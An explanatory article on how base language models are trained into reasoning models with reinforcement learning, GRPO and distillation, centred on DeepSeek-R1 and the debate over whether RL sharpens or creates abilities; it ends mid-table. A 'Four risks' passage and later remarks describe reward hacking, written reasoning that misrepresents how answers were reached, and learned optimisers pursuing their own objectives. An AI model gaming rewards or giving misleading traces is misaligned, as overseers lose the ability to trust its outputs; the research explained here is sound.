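# Training base language models with reinforcement learning and distilled chains of thought, and the risks this brings

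## From predicting text to being trained on results

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Almost every AI assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further, and much of this training now teaches the model to reason by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. They do this mainly by rewarding the model when its answers are right (reinforcement learning) or by training it on reasoning written by another model that was itself rewarded this way (distillation). Many models go through both. This training pushes the model towards text that earns rewards instead of text that resembles human writing, and several of the hazards that worry safety researchers start from that change.

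A small problem from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate each step. At a school, 834 students take music, and they make up two-thirds of all students. How many students attend the school? The answer is 1,251, but a hasty reader takes two-thirds of 834 and gets 556.

### The base model

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run documents through it and adjust its parameters (billions of numbers, written together as θ) so as to lower this loss:

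$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Each term is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The term is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. Lowering the sum therefore means giving a higher probability to the text that somebody wrote. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such models, reserves the name "base" for models that have only been pretrained.

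To produce text, the developer's software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The result is a continuation, which may not be an answer, because the loss is computed the same way for a question as for any other text. On a web page, the school problem might be followed by its solution, four multiple-choice options, the next exercise on the worksheet, or a pupil's complaint about homework, and a good predictor spreads its probability over all of these. The loss also doesn't favor true answers over false ones. If most pages with this kind of problem gave the hasty answer, 556 would be the better prediction.

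In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described how the company's base model GPT-3 might respond when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were one line on a random web page.

A base model can still answer questions if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. A few solved examples before the question are often enough. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted that GPT-3 did much worse without such examples on tasks like reading comprehension. They suggested that a question without examples looks too little like the pretraining text.

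### Chains of thought

A chain of thought, or trace, is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. For the school problem, the trace could be "One third of the school is 834 ÷ 2 = 417, so the whole school is 3 × 417 = 1,251." Writing this out helps because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "417", it only has to triple that number. Without the trace, it must get from the question to the total without writing down any steps.

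Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got such traces by prompting alone, without changing the model's parameters. They put eight worked examples before each question, and PaLM 540B, a large Google model, then beat the best earlier results on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

A base model's accuracy can improve with much less than eight examples. Wang, Dravid and colleagues made the open base model Olmo-3-7B begin its response with two fixed tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78% with one attempt per problem. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. When the response opened with the word "Answer" on a new line, the base model tended to give a short answer with no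 deliberation.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Prompts have to coax the behaviour out each time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes it the default, by continuing next-token training on chosen examples. The model receives the school problem followed by a response that somebody judged good, perhaps the two-step solution above. The loss is the one from pretraining, usually counted over the response only:

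$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $x$ the question and $y$ the response. The update raises the probability of "417" after "834 ÷ 2 =", and likewise for each other token of the example. What the model would have written if left to itself plays no part, so a habit of answering 556 changes only as a side effect.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced instruction tuning. They took a base model of 137 billion parameters, rewrote 62 existing language datasets as instructions using ten templates for each, and trained the model on the mixture. They tested it on types of task excluded from its training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the held-out tasks.

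The examples can also come from the model itself. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write traces for many questions, kept the traces that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the loop with the improved version. On a test of everyday common sense, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. When the model failed a question, the researchers gave it the correct answer as a hint and let it reason backwards, then removed the hint before training. The model was therefore trained on these traces as if it had found the answers unaided, which matters for how far anyone should trust a trace.

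### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL) nobody supplies the response. The model writes its own, something scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The field calls the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given everything so far, and a complete response sampled from it during training is a rollout. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to question $x$, training tries to raise the expected reward, and the gradient (the direction in which to move the parameters) is

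$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. This is close kin to fine-tuning. The log-probability of a response is there again, but the response is the policy's own and the reward sets its weight. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, wrong rollouts drop out of the formula altogether. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their filter does the same thing, and described STaR as an approximation to RL of this kind.

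Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for the school problem. Two end in the correct answer, 1,251, one ends in 556, and one stops without giving a number. Current methods usually compare each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts, and the difference is called its advantage. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares a group of rollouts for the same question. The average reward here is one half, so the two correct rollouts score half a point above average and the other two half a point below. The update raises the probability of tokens throughout the correct rollouts and lowers it throughout the failed ones, even in steps that had no influence on the outcome. A rollout that reached 1,251 through two errors that cancelled out would get the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

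The score can come from a rule or from a trained model. For the school problem, a program compares the final number with 1,251, and for code it runs tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. A request for a bedtime story has no correct answer to check against, so developers collect human comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this method at OpenAI. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and then ran RL against that reward model on 31,000. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When asked about the Moon landing, InstructGPT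 told the child that people had gone there and taken pictures.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on examples the teacher wrote. For the school problem, a reasoning model might write a long trace that tries 556, checks whether 834 is two-thirds of it, and starts again. The student learns to predict that trace token by token. Researchers call this off-policy distillation because the student's policy did not write the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it. If the student begins "834 × 2/3", a competent teacher would have put little probability on the multiplication sign, and the update moves the student's probabilities at that point towards the teacher's. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas RL gives it one score for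 the whole response.

The teacher need not be a larger model. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Askell and colleagues used a prompt to make a model behave better, then trained models to match the prompted model's output probabilities without the prompt. From the start, distillation transferred behavior as well as skill at tasks.

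The phrase "distilled reinforcement learning" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Loosely, it means training one model with RL and passing its behaviour to another, which may never receive a reward itself. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses it as the name of a particular algorithm, in which the student does undergo RL on its own rollouts and the teacher's probabilities determine how much of the credit for a successful rollout goes to each token.

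### The order of the stages

Developers usually train in this order:

1. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of general text.
2. Mid-training, with the same next-token loss on a smaller and more selective mixture, often heavy in mathematics and code.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and, for reasoning models, on traces.
4. Reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards, a reward model, or both.

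Post-training is all training after mid-training. It has historically used little compute and data compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That figure is for training on human preferences in 2022, so it is a poor guide to how much compute large RL runs use today.

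Few current pipelines keep to the list. The Chinese company DeepSeek described three routes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers produced R1-Zero by applying RL to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without fine-tuning it first. For the main model, R1, they fine-tuned the same base on thousands of conversational traces and ran RL. They then sampled many responses from the resulting model, kept the good ones (rejection sampling) and fine-tuned again, with ordinary writing tasks mixed in, before a second round of RL. They also fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on R1's output. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that those distilled models had no RL for reasoning of their own.

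Developers have also been moving post-training data into mid-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) draws its mid-training mixture from public post-training datasets, keeping only samples with explicitly marked reasoning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two versions of one base model, mid-trained on 100 billion tokens with and without records of models carrying out multi-step tasks. Both versions then received identical fine-tuning. The version trained on the records scored 2.5 to 6.6 points higher on three benchmarks of programming and command-line work, though the largest gap was on the noisiest of the three.

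### How basic is a base model?

If reasoning traces are added before post-training, a "base" model may have trained on a great deal of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. Olmo-3-7B used it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a stage whose data included thinking traces. Over the same stage, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. The base versions of two other open models, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, use the word about as often as Olmo-3-7B does after mid-training, while older base models such as Qwen2.5-32B hardly use it.

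Counts like these show when in training a habit appeared, but they don't prove which documents caused it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of the data by editing it. The word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training mixture, so they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mixture and repeated the mid-training. Responses forced to open with "Chicken" scored 2.4% on MATH-500 before the edit and 37.2% after it, nearly the same as with "Okay". The association between the opening word and accuracy therefore came from the text, without any reward.

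Leaving out synthetic data does not guarantee that a base model has never seen reasoning traces. DeepSeek's researchers report that they trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code in the data had exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. Whether a model counts as "base" is therefore a matter of degree. A behaviour that appears after RL may have been in the model beforehand, and where the traces came from another model, a kind of distillation took place before RL began.

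### Four risks

The same pipeline creates four risks. The first is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers intended. DeepSeek's researchers kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because they had found such models vulnerable to it. Second, a model that learns a bad habit on one narrow task may also misbehave in unrelated situations. Third, the written reasoning may mislead readers, since a model can be rewarded for the correct final answer even if the written steps aren't how it reached that answer. Fourth, training might produce a learned optimiser, a model that searches for outputs that serve an objective of its own. That objective would have agreed with the reward during training but might not agree with it afterwards.

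## Reinforcement learning applied to a base model

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most of the open research on reasoning models uses GRPO or a close variant. The way GRPO turns rewards into updates explains much of what reinforcement learning can and cannot teach a base model.

### GRPO step by step

One round of training runs like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to the same question $q$. The software keeps a copy of the policy as it stood at that moment, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
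2. A rule or a reward model gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage $A_i$ by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage, and lowers it in responses with a negative one.
5. A clip limits how far the update can push a token's probability away from its value under $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
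6. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, pulls the policy towards a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The advantage in step 3 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take the school problem again, with four rollouts of which only one reaches 1,251. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation arrives at +1.5 and −0.5.)

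*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage of each correct rollout simplifies to $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts in the group. In the example, this is √3, or 1.73. A single success among sixteen rollouts gets 3.87, while a success in a group where half succeed gets 1. GRPO therefore puts the most weight on rare successes, which helps when they come from a good idea but does harm when they come from a lucky guess.

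Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when a rollout correctly reaches 417 but ends up wrong because it doesn't triple it, training lowers the probability of "417" too. Training still works on average because useful steps appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, but it can take many rollouts for the difference to show.

Training maximises an average over tokens, taken first within each response, then across the responses in a group, and finally across questions. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes

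$$\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts because developers make several updates from one batch of responses. With ε = 0.2, a token in the correct rollout that started at a probability of 0.50 gains nothing more once it reaches 0.60. In a wrong rollout, the pressure on it stops at 0.40. DeepSeek chose a far looser limit for R1's first round of RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε as 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the clip applies. Its researchers found that a low value cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

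The last term is the KL penalty. For each token, $D_{i,t} = \rho - \log\rho - 1$, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the policy has made a token twice as likely as the reference model does, D is about 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied D by β = 0.001, which reduces it to about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift from the base model without setting a fixed limit on it.

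GRPO uses the group average in place of the value model that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains. This second network, often as large as the policy, predicts the final reward from a partly written response. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this prediction is especially hard for long traces, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. In their comparison on the MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute and less tuning.

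### Groups that teach nothing

If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The rewards from such a group contribute nothing to the update. The KL penalty can still change the parameters, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out, but that change doesn't depend on which answers were right.

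GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which is common for problems the model rarely solves. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of sixteen contains no success 85% of the time. If its success rate is exactly zero, GRPO never learns anything from the problem, however long training lasts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed at a training checkpoint and the model's relative performance. Some correlation is expected, because weaker models fail more problems.

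DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples others in their place. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as keeping only groups whose standard deviation is above zero. This requires extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average to produce at least one success and one failure. That is about 10 attempts at a 10% success rate and about 100 at 1%.

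Even when a group contains both right and wrong responses, its scores carry little information. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-Tuning in R1-Style Reinforcement Learning*, note that a right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit per response. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, so the correctness scores for the whole run carried at most about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Such a signal can select and strengthen some of the model's existing tendencies, but it could hardly supply a large body of new knowledge.

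### R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025, having trained it with RL from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Newer models have overtaken R1-Zero, but few developers have documented a large RL run from a base model in such detail. A short template prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. DeepSeek used simple rules to score the answer and the format, but did not score the reasoning itself.

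On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any reward for length. Reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one early instance, which DeepSeek's researchers called an "aha moment", the model stopped halfway through an equation to re-evaluate its work. They present the surge in "wait" as a sign that the model was developing reasoning strategies by itself,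 but two facts weaken that reading. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, around the time of the surge, and the researchers credit that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. The base model's pretraining data also contained many reasoning traces, so RL may have made an existing behavior more common.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and they mixed English and Chinese, sometimes within a single trace. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, so it didn't push the model to keep to one.

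### From R1-Zero to R1

The extra stages that produced R1 were mostly meant to turn a strong problem-solver into a usable product. DeepSeek published scores for each intermediate model. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's responses to a comparison model's.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | Why | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
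|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | To see what RL does without examples | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of tidied traces | Readable, conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning tasks, with a reward for keeping to one language | To win back reasoning ability and stop language mixing | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
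| Dev3 | Fine-tuned on filtered Dev2 responses and general data | Writing, factual questions, software work | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

For the "cold start" that produced Dev1, DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 usually writes "I". The researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects their own design choices more than any humanlike intelligence. Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

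RL then recovered most of the loss. The reward for language consistency was the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. When the researchers tested this reward separately on a smaller model, it kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. For Dev3 they went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them filtered reasoning traces. The final round of RL lasted 1,700 steps and used rewards from models of human preference only in the last 400, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

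R1 scores higher than R1-Zero on most of the published tests, but some of R1-Zero's ability was lost in making the model presentable. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 scored 71.5%.

### How much of the network changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. RL left most parameters effectively unchanged in every case, and in some it altered as few as 5%. With one algorithm, PRIME, about 20% of the parameters changed consistently, another 8% received updates that cancelled out, and around 70% were never updated. Supervised fine-tuning changed a much larger share of the parameters.

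Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered responses also produced sparse changes, so the sparsity may come from training on text the model was already likely to produce, rather than from rewards as such. Sparsity is also a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed, since even 5% of a model with 7 billion parameters is 350 million parameters.

### Counting attempts

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities. Some argue that it only sharpens the base model, by moving probability onto correct solutions that the base model already writes occasionally. Others argue that RL can discover solutions that the base model would practically never write. This matters for safety because, if RL only sharpens, an auditor could in principle find most of what it might amplify, including bad habits, by sampling the base model often enough. If RL can also discover new behaviors,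 that audit would miss some of them.

Both camps rely on a measure called pass@k. The model gets $k$ attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them is correct. Pass@k for a benchmark is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is simply the average accuracy of a single attempt. To reduce noise, researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and estimate

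$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ include at least one success.

Large values of $k$ reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 climbs from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model looks much better on an ordinary test even though it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

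### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions that other groups had trained by RL. Both models in each pair received the same prompts and token limit (16,384). The RL models scored higher at pass@1, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. With the 32-billion-parameter pair on the Minerva problem set, the base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

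A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest grade-school problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Luck is even less of a concern in programming, because a guess seldom passes a full set of tests.

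In their own RL experiments, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six RL algorithms gave nearly the same results. Going from 8 to 32 rollouts per question helped a little at large $k$, but the base model still scored higher. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap either.

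The way GRPO calculates its updates may explain why coverage shrinks. A solution that never appears in a group earns no reward, and it can lose probability as the update strengthens the solutions that appeared. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, call this a "rich-gets-richer" effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, cites a formal argument that algorithms in this family cannot make progress on a task if the base model never produces a correct answer.

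### The case for discovery

Setlur and Kumar accept that RL mostly sharpens what a base model can already do when rewards are only 0 or 1, training data is narrow, and length is limited to less than about 8,000 tokens. In their earlier work, RL with outcome rewards on 12,000 MATH problems rarely led a model to solve problems that the base model never solved in a large sample of attempts. With dense rewards, which also score intermediate steps, the trained model solved many problems that the fine-tuned starting model had failed in all 256 attempts.

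They think discovery happens when a model learns to chain skills it already has. Many base models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. A trace that proposes an answer, checks it and tries again is more likely to end correctly, so RL reinforces it, and traces grow longer. Eventually the model writes chains of attempts and checks that the base model would almost never have produced. It is debatable whether this counts as discovery. If each attempt within a trace succeeds 10% of the time and the model can reliably recognise a success, ten attempts in one trace succeed 65% of the time, the same as ten separate responses from the base model. RL has then turned pass@10 into pass@1. The chain adds something beyond that only if later attempts use what went wrong in earlier ones.

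*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the related argument that, on problems with many steps, RL makes a model more reliable at small sub-tasks it can already solve some of the time, and the model then produces whole solutions that the base model never did. For example, suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It would complete all 50 about once in 55 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the model would complete them about once in 13 attempts. It could then solve a problem that the base model almost never would, although it has only improved at steps it could already do.

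Prolonged training provides further evidence. Models trained with ProRL, a method that uses many more training steps than usual, eventually stopped improving. *BroRL* (2025) reports that raising the number of rollouts per question got a stalled model of 1.5 billion parameters learning again, and concludes that the plateau came from too little exploration. This result shows that the plateau was not a fixed limit, but it would take a comparison with the base model at large $k$ to show that the extra ability lay outside the base model's reach.

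*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) does make such a comparison for competitive programming. RL on writing solutions raised coverage above the starting checkpoint's at every budget up to 256 attempts, while RL on checking solutions did not. The paper suggests that programming offers a richer space of solutions and a stronger reward signal than mathematics. However, the starting checkpoint had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, so this is not a comparison with a base model.

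The clearest evidence that RL can discover new strategies comes from an artificial setting. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a controlled task with 80 held-out problems at five levels of difficulty, all too long to solve within the allowed budget without a shortcut. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model reliably solved such problems within 16. Some newly discovered shortcuts may be invalid moves that still earn the reward, so the researchers audited the traces to separate these from legitimate ones.

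A base model that fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts may still be able to solve it with a different opening. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 base models have a small set of stable strategies, and that ordinary sampling relies heavily on one of them. When the first group of rollouts all failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved substantially more problems than the same number of attempts with the usual one.

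### Later tests of the sharpening view

Some of the newest results show the same crossover. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with a checkpoint after 200 steps of RL. RL added 2.1 points at pass@1 and about 4.8 points between pass@4 and pass@16, but the base model solved more problems at pass@64. The experiment cost about three dollars and tested one checkpoint on one dataset, which is too little to support the paper's verdict that RL "does not expand".

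Bangera and Gupta (2026) also argue for sharpening in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, but their numbers are more ambiguous. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen pass@256 fall. Their better evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to detect planted reasoning errors. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, so RL had apparently not improved the model's internal representation of mistakes. But such a change would be hard to detect in a small model that gained only three points.

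Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce RL's gains by intervening on the base model as it generated text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and then tested several explanations for the improvement.

If RL literally only sharpened the base model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened version of that distribution should give the same gain without training. Power sampling does this by drawing whole responses in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power, here the fourth, which makes likely responses much more likely. On the easier MATH-500 problems, this recovered 18% of RL's gain. On AIME, it did no better than always taking the most probable token. The sampler also worked poorly on long responses, and more of them ended without an answer, so a better sampler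 might recover more of the gain.

Next, Zhang and colleagues had the base model generate responses, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35%. Wang, Dravid and colleagues had closed the whole gap on MATH-500 with a two-token opening for Olmo-3-7B, so an opening cue seems to recover less of the gain on harder problems. The rest of the gain did not come from imitating the RL model's style. Accuracy dropped to 4.5% when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, and most of the tokens taken from the RL model in the successful responses they examined were ordinary words.

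This exposes a weakness in one of the arguments for sharpening. Yue and colleagues found that the RL model's responses were highly predictable to the base model, and concluded that these reasoning paths already existed in the base model. But they measured this on only two problems, and averaged over every token. If 4% of the tokens account for nearly all the difference in accuracy, the average could easily hide their effect.

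Zhang and colleagues also tested coverage. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, so RL no longer had a lead, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, while its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The RL model's choices were evidently more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, and some of the lost coverage comes from how narrowly it samples. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove RL created reasoning paths that were unavailable before.

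Sharpening explains most of the measured results in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and modest amounts of training. The evidence for discovery comes from settings with richer rewards, longer chains of steps or tasks built to test for it. The review mentioned earlier takes a similar view, that RL sharpens behaviour where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. None of these comparisons includes a training run as large as those at the leading laboratories. The largest models that Yue and colleagues tested are about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size.

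Whichever way the dispute is resolved, surprisingly few examples can be enough to teach a base model what another model learned through RL. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on logic puzzles, had it write solutions to 1,000 of them, and fine-tuned the original base model on those solutions. The fine-tuned model performed as well as the RL-trained one.

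## Training on reasoning written by an RL-trained teacher

Fine-tuning a base model on those 1,000 solutions is a small-scale example of off-policy distillation. A developer runs RL on only one model and then trains other models on the text that model generates.

### From prompts to a trained student

The developer starts with many prompts, most of them with reference answers. The teacher writes several responses to each, and a filter discards those with a wrong answer or an unreadable trace. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining responses, including their traces. Suppose the teacher writes eight responses to the school problem. Six reach the correct answer, 1,251, but one of the six switches between English and Chinese, so five become training examples. If one of these tries 556, checks it and starts again, fine-tuning raises the probability of both the false start and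 the correction.

DeepSeek's set, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, has 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code. About 600,000 are reasoning traces, which the researchers sampled from the checkpoint at the end of R1's first round of RL (Dev2). They kept only correct responses, checking some answers with rules and using DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose assistant, to judge others against a reference answer. Because the checkpoint's output was sometimes chaotic, they also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The roughly 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning came largely from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, the researchers prompted V3 to write a chain of thought first, but they didn't do so for simple queries such as "hello".

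An average example has 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek used it to train Dev3, and then fine-tuned six smaller models on the same data for two to three epochs (passes through the set), without any RL:

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
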